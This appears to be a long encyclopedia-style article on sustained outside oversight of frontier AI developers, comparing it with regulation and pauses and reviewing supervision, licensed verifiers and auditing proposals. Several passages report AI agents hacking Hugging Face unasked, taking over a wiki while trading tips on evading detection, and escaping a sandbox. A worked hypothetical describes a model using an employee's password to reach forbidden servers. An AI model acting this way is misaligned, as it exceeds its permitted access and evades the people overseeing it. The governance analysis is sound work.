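# Sustained public and institutional oversight of advanced AI

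## What oversight of advanced AI means, and how it differs from regulation and from a pause

Oversight of advanced AI is a continuing arrangement in which people outside a developer's chain of command get information about its work, judge it, and can bring about consequences. It mainly concerns frontier developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The overseers may be civil servants, independent evaluators, members of parliament or, in some proposals, a panel of ordinary citizens.

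Much of the risk from an AI model now arises before its public release, so a check at release would come too late to catch it. Developers use their own models for research and operations, including models they have not released, and this internal use can give a model access to company servers and a role in building its successor. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI had become better at building the next generation of AI. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. Accidents can also happen without any customer being involved. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had hacked the open-source repository Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to attack.

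Outsiders learn of such incidents mostly from the developer. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that OpenAI had kept quiet about an earlier episode in which agents took over a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits and swapped tips on evading detection. Researchers found that episode, but nobody knows how many others have gone unnoticed.

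AI companies can have competitive reasons for secrecy without acting in bad faith. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures on how well the company's successive models predict text, and explained that the decision had taken some thought because the figures help competitors (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied with Anthropic's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and remarked that laboratories rarely share this kind of data.

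### Three arrangements compared

Information, in the definition above, means facts the developer has not chosen to publish, such as logs, test results, training plans and staff's answers to questions. Judgement means comparing those facts with a goal, and the public should have a say in that goal. Consequence means anything that changes what the developer does, from an embarrassing report to an order that stops a training run. A consultant who sees everything and disapproves, but whose contract forbids disclosure, has information and judgement but not consequence.

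Unlike oversight, regulation consists of general, legally binding rules that lawmakers set in advance about what developers must or must not do. A pause halts some kind of AI development for a period or until developers meet a condition. Pacing, a word that spread in 2026, means slowing or capping the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it.

| | Regulation | Pause | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
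| What triggers it | An act the rule covers, such as a release or an incident | An alarm, or a political decision | Nothing in particular; the watching goes on in quiet times |
| How long it lasts | Until lawmakers change it | Until a date or a condition | As long as the developer builds such systems |
| Who decides | Lawmakers beforehand, then agencies and courts | Whoever can stop the work: a company, a government, or rivals acting together | The overseers, case by case, within the powers they have |
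| What it needs to know | Which acts will cause harm, and how to define them | Whether everyone has stopped, and when it is safe to resume | What is happening inside the developer now |
| How it fails | The rule ages, or aims at the wrong thing | Someone carries on, or nobody uses the time | Overseers lose access, lose independence, or find things and change nothing |

One problem with rules is that regulators often lack the information to judge complicated trade-offs, as Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, crediting the point to the economist Friedrich Hayek. Another is that the effects of a technology are often hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily, which is known as the Collingridge dilemma. Compute thresholds are a small example of the difficulty. Anthropic has proposed a law whose duties start above a certain amount of computing power used in training.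 According to The Decoder, the company wants the criteria reviewed at least once a year, since dangerous models will probably need less and less computing power.

Oversight avoids some of this, because an overseer can react to something no legislator imagined. But an overseer can be captured, drifting towards serving the company. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) explains capture in terms of pay. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. An evaluator who works in the same building, has the same skills and earns a fifth as much will sooner or later apply for one of them. Paying the evaluator the same salary from the same investors' money would also end their independence.

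### One incident under each arrangement

Suppose a developer has an unreleased model that writes and tests training code. A security engineer notices that for nine days the model has been using an employee's password to reach servers it wasn't permitted to use, and has copied some files. No customer has lost anything, and nobody outside the company knows about the incident.

With rules alone, nothing happens if they apply only at release, because the company has released nothing. Rules that require incident reports are more useful. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's proposed law would require a developer to report a serious security incident to an agency within 15 days. The company's lawyers could spend a week deciding whether a few copied files count as "serious", and the agency might not hear until the last permitted day. Any fine would come months later, and the model may have kept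 working throughout. Still, the reporting duty binds careless developers as well as conscientious ones, and the penalty doesn't depend on anyone's goodwill.

A pause can be much quicker, provided somebody holds stop authority, the power to halt a training run, a release or a running system. If the company's head of security has that power, they can stop the model on Monday afternoon. A government order might take weeks, and an agreement among rivals might take months. In a case close to the first of these, OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped a training sandbox (a sealed-off test environment), as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Switching the model off doesn't explain why it used the password, so someone still has to read the logs, decide what would count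 as a fix, and say when work may resume. If only the company does this, commercial pressure strongly influences the date.

A standing overseer with access to security alerts could learn of the incident that Monday or at the next weekly review. She would then ask for the nine days of logs, talk to the engineer, and check earlier models for the same pattern. By Friday she may know whether the cause was a badly configured account or something in the model's training. She could then press for tighter permissions, ask an agency to order a halt, or publish her findings. She could also miss the incident entirely if the engineer doesn't report it or the logs are in a system she can't open.

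Oversight, regulation and a pause each achieve little alone. Without monitoring, a pause depends on developers keeping their word, which is why Amodei calls outside evaluators with employee-like access the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down. A rule against undisclosed incidents does nothing about an incident like the one on the German wiki until somebody notices it. An overseer without legal backing can only publish its findings. Publication has some influence on customers and legislators, but a developer that invited its overseers in can also end their access. Amodei cites as a precedent bank supervisors, officials who work inside banks with broad rights to information and discretion over how to use it. Karpf answers that they are there only because the government requires it, backed by the threat of heavy fines.

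Oversight also helps lawmaking. In 2025, Amodei backed rules that required only disclosure because he thought the resulting evidence would later let lawmakers aim binding rules at real dangers.

### Proposals to stop or slow development

The best-known call for a pause came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter urging all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the halt to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree to stop. They argued that developers were racing to build systems that nobody could reliably understand or control, and that safety work needed time to catch up.

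Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively, so studying them would have taught researchers little about dangerous ones. This argument is reasonable for laboratory research but weaker for institutions, because training inspectors, writing standards and passing laws takes years, and none of that had to wait for a more deceptive model.

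In July 2026, employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that automated AI research might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that deliberate pacing would need, but they did not ask anyone to slow down. They argued that no company or country is in a position to slow down alone and that the tools do not yet exist. A GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved the list on 28 July, when it held 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Nolan (2026) put the number higher a day later, in *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help*.

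The request is modest, which helps explain why so many people signed the statement. Someone who opposes slowing down today can still want the option. The drawback is that the statement binds nobody, including Amodei, Kaplan, Pachocki and the chief scientist of Meta AI, who all signed it and are among the people with the most influence over the pace. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that laboratories should start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

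Amodei's essay followed in September, with three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such coordination difficult.
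3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists the agreements Amodei has in mind for the third step. The easiest is a ban on narrow and plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Next is testing models before release, and the hardest is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers while letting each side keep its deterrent.

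Amodei argues for acting now because progress has sped up and because current models, unlike those of 2023, are worth studying. He believes that even an extra year or two of alignment work (work on making models behave as their developers intend) could greatly reduce the risk. In a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, because he thinks that authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, that the benefits are large, and that developers can build AI safely. The sequel also sketches a law that would include outside evaluators, a speed limit and pacing. Anthropic took some steps without waiting for such a law. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reported that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before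 using any new frontier model to improve later ones.

Karpf, a critic of the plan, reads it as an industry regulating itself on terms that suit Anthropic, and notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the company's stock-market listing. The charge of self-regulation is partly unfair, since Amodei announced the first step and asked governments to impose it on other developers in the same essay. The objection that developers would pay their own evaluators is harder to dismiss. As The Decoder describes it, Anthropic's proposed law would have developers hire an evaluator "with no financial ties to them", but hiring the evaluator would itself create a financial tie. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would at least stop companies from shopping for a lenient one.

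Anthropic hopes to pull rivals towards better practice by leading the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that this also pulls them towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He argues that this is a poor trade if Anthropic's best practice still falls well short of what safety requires.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but developers would have to prove their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold. Shared limits would appeal to OpenAI, which says its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, because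 cautious developers would no longer fall behind. Constantin points out that the post does not say where the first limit would sit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke it. Downes (2026), in a short commentary with the same title, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh on the principle, but if no one checks compliance or penalises violations, each developer is left to judge its own safeguards.

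The yardstick has drawn the most technical criticism. OpenAI suggests perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of learning from text. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words), take the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and average the negative logarithms:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens), perplexity = e^L

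L is the "loss". A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next token as someone guessing the roll of a fair eight-sided die. A lower perplexity means better predictions, and a cap on capabilities would forbid models with a perplexity below some value.

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and wants to collaborate on shared measures, but he writes that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, which a complete pacing regime would need to mitigate. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code by trial and reward. A cap on loss alone would therefore let developers keep improving their models through reinforcement learning.

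Ivanov's independent study, *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared open-weight models of equal perplexity over time. Their scores on a general capability index still rose about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models (52%, with a 95% confidence interval of 35 to 75%). If the same held for the leading closed models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a perplexity cap could at best halve the speed of progress.

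Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, warn that a developer could game a cap on perplexity. For example, a model that never outputs the letter Z gives zero probability to any text that contains one, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Subtler tricks would be harder to spot. They also worry about overhang, in which researchers keep finding better algorithms that the cap stops them from using, and a thief, or a developer that broke the agreement, could then use all the stored progress at once. They would still support the cap as a start if a reasonable third party adjudicated it and competent auditors read the training code and data, which means that even a limit on a single number requires checks inside the company.

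Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, would have the number chosen by a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both laboratories and national governments. OpenAI took a similar position in a 2023 post on the governance of superintelligence. It wrote that people around the world should democratically set the bounds for AI systems, but admitted that it did not yet know how to design the mechanism.

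### The dispute over scope

Should oversight cover only catastrophes, or also everyday harms, such as deepfakes and chatbots that are bad for children, and wider goals, such as secure jobs?

In his policy essay, Amodei argues that government should have the power to block a model for only four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He wants this limit partly because an official who can stop a model on any ground can stop it for political reasons, and he also asks for explicit protection against favouritism. Altman, Brockman and their then colleague Ilya Sutskever gave a different reason for narrow oversight in 2023. In a passage quoted by The Decoder, they warned that applying similar standards to much weaker systems would dilute attention to the most powerful ones. Mowshowitz argues that states must stay free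 to regulate frontier risks, while a single federal rule might be enough for content labelling, deepfakes and child safety.

People who want a wider scope start from harms that have already happened. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the commission could do much more to hold the industry liable for the harms its products cause. A narrow list also leaves out things its own supporters fear. For example, serious economic disruption is not one of the four, though Amodei lists it among the main risks of AI in his September essay.

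The disagreement is stronger over what powers overseers should have than over what information they should collect. Amodei would keep the blocking power narrow, but he wants governments to collect far more data on jobs lost to AI. In the November essay, as Mowshowitz quotes it, he also insists that obeying an AI law should not shield a company from lawsuits over harm it carelessly causes. This approach would leave everyday harms to the courts, which act after the damage and depend on someone finding the evidence. An evaluator testing for bioweapons capability might well find that evidence first, such as test results showing that a chatbot gives dangerous advice to teenagers. Under a strictly narrow mandate, she would have no duty to report it and perhaps no right to.

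## Theory: what an overseer must know, be able to do, and have time for

An evaluator who happens to find an AI system giving dangerous advice to teenagers may or may not report it, depending partly on whom she works for and what they asked her to look at. Economists and political scientists study such situations as principal–agent problems. A principal hands a job to an agent, who usually knows more about the work and wants somewhat different things. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) applies the idea to elections, where voters are the principals and officials the agents. Few voters have time to look up how their representative voted, and fewer still could tell whether a law made them better off. When one voter does this work, the others benefit too, so each has a reason to leave it to someone else.

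With AI, several of these relationships form a chain. The public relies on government, government relies on developers, and a developer's board relies on its executives. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that at every link, the people making decisions may know more than those who depend on them, and may have stronger reasons to go ahead than to stop. For example, an engineer reads the logs, a manager sends the board a two-line summary, and the agency gets only what the lawyers include in a letter. An overseer can reduce the number of people this information passes through, but she is one more agent. She depends on the developer for access, and outsiders can't easily tell whether she is any good.

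### Accountability needs more than disclosure

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, an article about the European Union, Bovens (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Some scholars would leave out the consequences, but Bovens keeps them because the possibility of a sanction, even if it is never used, separates being answerable from volunteering information.

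Someone other than the forum can impose the consequence. Ombudsmen and audit offices usually can't enforce their recommendations, but parliament can press the minister, who can press the agency. An evaluator without stop authority can therefore hold a developer to account if somebody further along the chain will act on her findings.

By this definition, publishing a safety framework on its website does not make a company accountable, because the company need not answer questions about it. Public consultation is not accountability either, because it informs decisions before they are made, whereas accountability concerns past conduct. The citizens' assembly that Landemore proposes would set the pace of AI development, but someone would still have to question developers afterwards about whether they had kept to it.

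Even an honest disclosure directs attention to what the company chose to disclose. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, cite evidence that the contents of social media platforms' political ad archives influenced what journalists covered during elections. They want the public to have independent sources of information but accept that outsiders will always rely partly on a company's own records. Financial auditors, for example, use the work of internal auditors, and central banks use banks' own models in stress tests.

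Finding the responsible person is also hard, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. If a model misuses an employee's password, one person may have set the permissions, another designed the training and a third dismissed the alert. A forum can hold the whole organisation liable, blame whoever is at the top, blame every member, or judge each person by their own contribution. Bovens considers individual judgement by far the fairest way to assign blame, but it also requires the most evidence. Holding the organisation liable avoids the need to identify individuals, but nobody inside may then feel responsible.

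### Patrols and alarms

In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz divided the US Congress's oversight of government agencies into "police patrols" and "fire alarms". The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) quotes their definitions. In police-patrol oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's activities on its own initiative to find and discourage violations, as in annual budget hearings. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine decisions, bring charges and seek remedies. In 2014, for instance, news media and an inspector general reported that patients at veterans' hospitals faced long waits for care and that some had died while waiting. Congress then investigated and passed a law.

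Alarms take Congress little effort because other people do the watching. McCubbins and Schwartz concluded that a legislature that seems to neglect oversight may be relying on alarms instead. But Cameron and Gordon describe several ways in which alarms fail. Complaints can be one-sided. Students, for example, protest about a grade that is too low but never about one that is too high. Somebody with extreme views may sound the alarm so often that nobody listens. And if the audience can't easily check an accusation, the accused can dismiss it as fake.

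Oversight that relies on people raising the alarm works best when a harm has a victim who notices it. Parents can complain about a chatbot, for example. But if an unreleased model copies files inside a company, only an employee is likely to raise the alarm, and the proof is on the company's own servers. Overseers therefore need to inspect internal use regularly instead of waiting for someone to report a problem.

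Patrols are better at finding repeated violations than rare ones. Suppose an overseer inspects a random tenth of a developer's training runs and recognises any violation she sees. She has only a 10% chance of catching a violation that occurred in a single run. If it occurred in 20 runs, her chance of catching it at least once is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. For rare violations, an overseer still needs employees who will come forward, and enough access to check what they tell her.

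### Escalation and capture

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, is the standard source for the enforcement pyramid, which describes how an overseer can respond once she has found a problem. The base is persuasion and advice, which are cheap and used most often. If those fail, the regulator moves up to warnings and penalties, and at the top it can put the firm out of business. Rosenbacke and colleagues stress that the lower steps depend on the upper ones, since a warning means little to a company that knows no order will follow.

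Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, notes that the gradual escalation the pyramid calls for has proved difficult in many respects, and suggests that practitioners like the idea partly because it endorses the professional autonomy they want anyway.

Persuasion also requires the regulator and the company to get along, which is how capture can start. In the classic statement of the problem, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries seek out regulation and shape it to their benefit. Some scholars, as Wansley (2015) notes, come close to giving up on regulation in the public interest, while others think the influence of interest groups is greatly exaggerated.

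The Roosevelt Institute's *Rethinking Regulation* (2016) points to two ways regulators can be captured without bribes: officials share a social background with economic elites, and they increasingly rely on industry for data. An AI overseer is exposed to both pressures, because most of the people who can read a training log come from the same small field, and the developer owns the log. Karpf's argument about salaries adds a third pressure.

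Ayres and Braithwaite (1991) argue in *Tripartism* that limiting officials' discretion, rotating staff and giving an agency several industries to watch all make regulatory capture harder, but also make cooperation harder. They propose tripartism instead, which gives public interest groups a formal role beside the regulator and the company. Braithwaite goes further in *responsive regulation*, an online summary of the theory, arguing that money will corrupt regulation unless a third party is involved.

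The third party can sometimes have influence just by being able to turn up. In the early 1980s an Australian consumer federation had the resources to sit on only about 50 standard-setting committees at a time. It sometimes declined a seat and asked for the drafts and minutes instead. The standards association still warned the federation when a committee was dealing with an issue such as product safety, because it expected the federation to find out anyway and make trouble. An AI safety group with a right to see an evaluator's findings might have a similar effect without attending every meeting.

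But somebody must choose the group, and the choice may be political. Ayres and Braithwaite discuss having parties name their preferred groups in election platforms, or giving every citizen a voucher to fund one. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a critique, argues that they underrate the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence. A safety charity that depended on donations from AI company staff, for example, would have a conflict of interest as a guardian. Ayres and Braithwaite call their case purely theoretical. They also conclude that some capture is desirable, because a regulator who cares about a firm's interests is less tempted to punish it when it is cooperating in good faith.

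Oversight can also be a formality even when the overseer is honest. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt procedures that make them look legitimate, then keep those procedures separate from the actual work. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a committee that exists but has no influence. They recommend asking how many decisions changed after a challenge, and whether anyone has ever used or tested the power to stop. They don't treat the number of stops as a score, since frequent stops can mean either vigilant supervision or weak control earlier on.

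### When cutting a safeguard pays

Suppose a developer is tempted to skip a month of tests before putting a new model to work on its own code. Skipping them brings a gain, g. The company pays for it only if three things happen in turn:

1. An overseer inspects, with probability p.
2. The inspection detects the missing tests, with probability d.
3. Somebody imposes a consequence, with probability q.

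The chance that all three happen is p × d × q. If the consequence costs the company c, then the average cost of skipping the tests is p × d × q × c, and skipping does not pay if

p × d × q × c ≥ g

If a company gains $50 million by skipping the tests and the fine is $1 million, the maximum for a first violation under New York's new law, it comes out $49 million ahead even when inspection, detection and punishment are all certain. Hiring more inspectors can't change that, because no probability can exceed 1. To deter the company, the consequence must be at least as large as the gain, and larger if the company might escape punishment. The smallest consequence that deters is g ÷ (p × d × q). The table uses the same $50 million gain and invented probabilities.

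| Situation | p | d | q | Smallest consequence that deters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything is certain | 1 | 1 | 1 | $50 million |
| Standing overseer with good access and legal backing | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | $99 million |
| The same overseer, but others seldom act on her findings | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | $794 million |
| Occasional inspections | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | $1 billion |

An overseer who works on site but has no one to act on her reports deters only slightly better than an occasional inspector. This is a serious weakness of plans that offer only access.

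The authority to halt a product can deter a company when a modest fine can't. If the product earns $5 million a day, a two-week halt costs $70 million, which would be enough to deter the company if the halt were certain. At the odds in the second row, the halt would have to last about 20 days.

The formula leaves out a lot. c should include damage to the company's reputation. Losing customers or researchers might harm the company far more than a fine, but only if the finding becomes public. The company acts on the probabilities it believes, and field experiments outside AI have tested how people respond to the threat of inspection.

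The formula doesn't fit honest error. A penalty can't deter a mistake that nobody has noticed, though an overseer may find it. Very heavy penalties may even lower d by giving staff a reason to hide what went wrong. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that people who face too much personal exposure will choose whichever decision is easiest to defend. They propose judging people on whether they disclosed the evidence and answered the warnings, rather than on how things turned out.

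Irreversible harm is a bigger problem. The inequality compares only the company's own gain and loss, so it includes harm to others only if somebody makes the company pay for it. A company can't pay more than it owns, and payment doesn't reverse a catastrophe. When a step could cause such harm, someone needs the power to stop the company from taking it.

The formula also treats a penalty next year as equal to a gain today. Ayres and Braithwaite use a model of repeated encounters, developed by Robert Axelrod and John Scholz, in which a regulator and a firm can each cooperate or cheat. Both play "tit for tat", cooperating at the start and then copying the other's last move. Write T for the payoff from cheating a cooperative partner, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual cheating and S for cooperating with a cheat. Cooperation lasts only if δ, the weight a player gives to the next round, satisfies

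δ > (T − R)/(T − P) and δ > (T − R)/(R − S)

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the discount factor δ must exceed two thirds. δ combines ordinary impatience with the chance that there will be another round. If a developer expects that the first company to reach superintelligence will win for good, it will put that chance low, and threats about the future will do little to deter it.

### Reviews that can't keep up

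Oversight also fails if the findings arrive too late. Rosenbacke and colleagues draw on cybernetics, the study of control systems, to describe control as a loop in which people observe the system, compare it with what they intended, and intervene. If the system changes faster than people can complete the loop, they keep their formal authority but lose practical control.

If a new model arrives every r weeks and a team takes k weeks to review one, roughly k/r models arrive during each review. Keeping up therefore requires at least k/r teams.

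The testing firm Artificial Analysis counted four model releases from Google DeepMind in seven weeks in autumn 2026, so r is 1.75 weeks. If k is three weeks, the length of one outside assessment at Anthropic, then k/r is about 1.7, and keeping up takes two teams. With only one team, each model waits a week and a quarter longer for its review than the one before, and the fourth review ends nearly seven weeks after that model's release. At that pace, about 30 models would be released in a year and the team would finish reviewing 17.

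With two teams, each gets a new model every three and a half weeks and has half a week to spare between reviews. That margin is thin because releases don't come at even intervals. If reviews took four weeks, the overseer would need a third team. Models released so close together may have enough in common to shorten later reviews, but an overseer of internal use would also have to check unreleased models.

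Extra teams don't make any single review faster, either. People would still use each model for three weeks before the verdict, unless the review started earlier or the developer delayed the release. Escalating through four steps of the enforcement pyramid, with two weeks for a reply at each, would take longer than Google DeepMind took to release all four models.

Finishing every review on schedule would not settle whether the developer should proceed. Rosenbacke and colleagues use the term "review debt" for what builds up when a developer trains or deploys a new generation before anyone has adequately assessed the important uncertainties, incidents and capability changes found in the previous one. Suppose a review ends on time, and so counts as done in the capacity calculation, but notes that nobody knows why the model used an employee's password. If that model then helps to train its successor,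 the unanswered question carries over.

One proposal is for developers to publish two durations for each new generation of models. Time to build runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. Time to check is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review whose scope was fixed beforehand. The review covers what the model can now do, what people can no longer trust it with, and what remains unexplained. The developer would also publish a rule stating what must be complete before the next major step. It could do all this alone and without revealing much about capabilities, but it would have to measure both durations itself until there is a supervisor to do so.

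Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that neither number measures safety. A review's length does not show how good it is, and in principle, checking need not take less time than training. If building time falls from 20 weeks to 10 while checking time stays at five, the checks are no worse, but reviewers have less time before the next model arrives. They also expect developers to manipulate the clocks, for example by starting the building clock late or defining a complete review so narrowly that it omits the difficult questions. They propose that the supervisor keep the raw logs and publish every change to the counting rules. Three of the paper's four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review.

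Their best evidence that delay should be measured is the episode in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Even with full access inside the company, engineers who saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 understood its wider significance only after an audit in July, about two months later. Neither of the two clocks would have recorded that gap, so a developer would also have to log, for each incident, when someone saw the first sign and when someone understood it.

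## Design proposals: supervisors, licensed verifiers and auditors

Somebody outside a developer must be able to read its logs and insist on an answer to find out how long it took to understand a warning. In October 2026, Rosenbacke and colleagues found no laboratory that had described who outside the company could stop anything. Several detailed proposals would create such a role, using government supervisors, private verifiers, auditors or a clearinghouse for the whole industry. Nobody has tried them on AI, apart from early trials of the lightest kind of audit. The case for each rests on its design or on analogies with banking, accounting or medicine, with no results to check it against.

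### Public supervision

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes a legal ban on certain activities unless the developer accepts supervision. The ban could cover, for example, training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. Officials could then read internal documents, observe meetings and interview staff at any level without opening a formal investigation. They would also choose how to respond, from informal advice to required changes, a delayed release or, in extreme cases, the loss of a licence. At first they might do little more than share good safety practices between developers.

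Supervision would let a government build expertise now and postpone detailed rules about dangers that are still speculative. Supervisors would also see how developers use AI internally.

The same discretion lets an official treat two companies differently for no good reason, or leave both unsure what will satisfy her. Wills concedes this and relies on careful design and hiring to address it. The full paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, also limits supervision to cases where it can do the job, no other kind of regulation can, and the goal matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion. This test is sensible for a legislature but gives a company little protection once the supervisor is in place.

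Scope creep is another worry, since a body with such wide access will attract complaints about all kinds of AI problems. Wills would confine it to the most capable systems and the most serious risks and leave the rest to other regulators, which works only if those regulators exist and do their job.

Bennett adds that the same officials should follow one company continuously, because companies learn to game predictable reports and, in a fast-moving industry, things can go wrong between inspections. The model is bank supervision. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people assigned exclusively to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. The teams spent most of their time on the daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports that large banks sent them. They also held regular meetings and occasionally examined a single topic in depth. Supervisors don't have to be based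 at the company. One US banking agency stations staff in banks permanently, while British regulators mostly do not.

Such attention is expensive, so it suits industries with high stakes and few firms. Bennett counts three to six US companies at the AI frontier. At the Federal Reserve's ratio, they would need between 45 and 120 supervisors. That is a small agency, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that only a few hundred people evaluate the safety of frontier AI full time. Wills suggests that governments can attract such people by offering public service and real authority, even if they can't match industry salaries. That may work better for recruiting staff than for keeping them.

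Constant contact also makes capture more likely. Wills's remedies include moving supervisors between companies at least every five years, making them wait before taking a job with a company they supervised, examining one issue across several companies at once, and assigning someone to argue the opposite case. The five-year limit suits banks better than AI companies. An official assigned to OpenAI in December 2021, nearly a year before ChatGPT's release, could stay until December 2026. But shorter postings would reduce the knowledge that justifies having a dedicated team.

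Even large teams of supervisors depend on the company to collect and sort most of what they read. Banks forbid staff to discuss work on private messaging services so that supervisors can check their conversations, but bankers can still talk in person. Supervisors' files would also be a target for hackers. Supervisors could reduce this risk by examining a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, on the developer's premises without taking a copy.

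### Licensed private verifiers

If governments can't hire enough experts to oversee AI developers, they could license private firms to do it. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed this in 2023 and called it "regulatory markets". Mehta (2026) summarises the proposal in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*: the government sets the outcomes it wants, and licensed private regulators compete to provide oversight to developers. The government audits those regulators. Competition should reward firms that find better ways to check a model, but it can also reward lenient ones, and the government would still need some expertise of its own to catch them.

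Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes voluntary certification. Developers that joined would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models, which gives them a reason to join without a mandate. The protection also makes lenient certification more harmful, because people harmed by misuse could lose a legal claim even if the certifier's check was too lenient to find problems. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US non-profit, warns that a badly built system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

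Under several current schemes, developers would typically choose and pay their own certifiers. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes mandatory insurance instead, since an insurer that must pay for accidents wants an accurate assessment. This argument is persuasive for ordinary losses but weaker for a catastrophe whose damages exceed what the insurer could pay. Brundage and colleagues also doubt that insurance suits the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

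The most complete plan for separating payment from choice comes from Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. An independent verification organisation, or IVO, is a private body with official approval to check AI systems against set criteria. Suppose an education company builds a tutor on a frontier developer's model. The check would run roughly like this:

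1. The law says which uses need an outside check, depending on matters such as how severe and reversible the harm could be.
2. Verifiers approved for work on AI in education bid for the job. Each submits a plan naming the version, its users, the test methods and the evidence it needs.
3. A fund administrator chooses one and pays it from compulsory company fees. The education company can object to a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but it can't pick a replacement.
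4. The verifier asks the developer how it built and tested the model, and asks the education company for logs, complaints and evidence of how pupils use the tutor. An oversight body checks that the requests are proportionate, and an arbitration authority makes a binding decision if a company refuses.
5. The verifier reports what passed, what failed and what it could not assess. The company can respond, fix the problems and undergo a retest.
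6. The company and the oversight body get the full report. Regulators and courts get it when someone must order a correction. Parents and schools can read a public statement of what the verifier tested, the result and its limits.

The fund pays when the verifier completes agreed stages of work, whatever the result. It also keeps a reserve for retests and incidents, and neither the companies nor the original verifier can veto its use. The arrangement is partly modeled on US drug regulation, where company fees have helped fund official reviews of new medicines since 1992. "Insufficient evidence" is a valid finding, so a developer can't pass by withholding documents.

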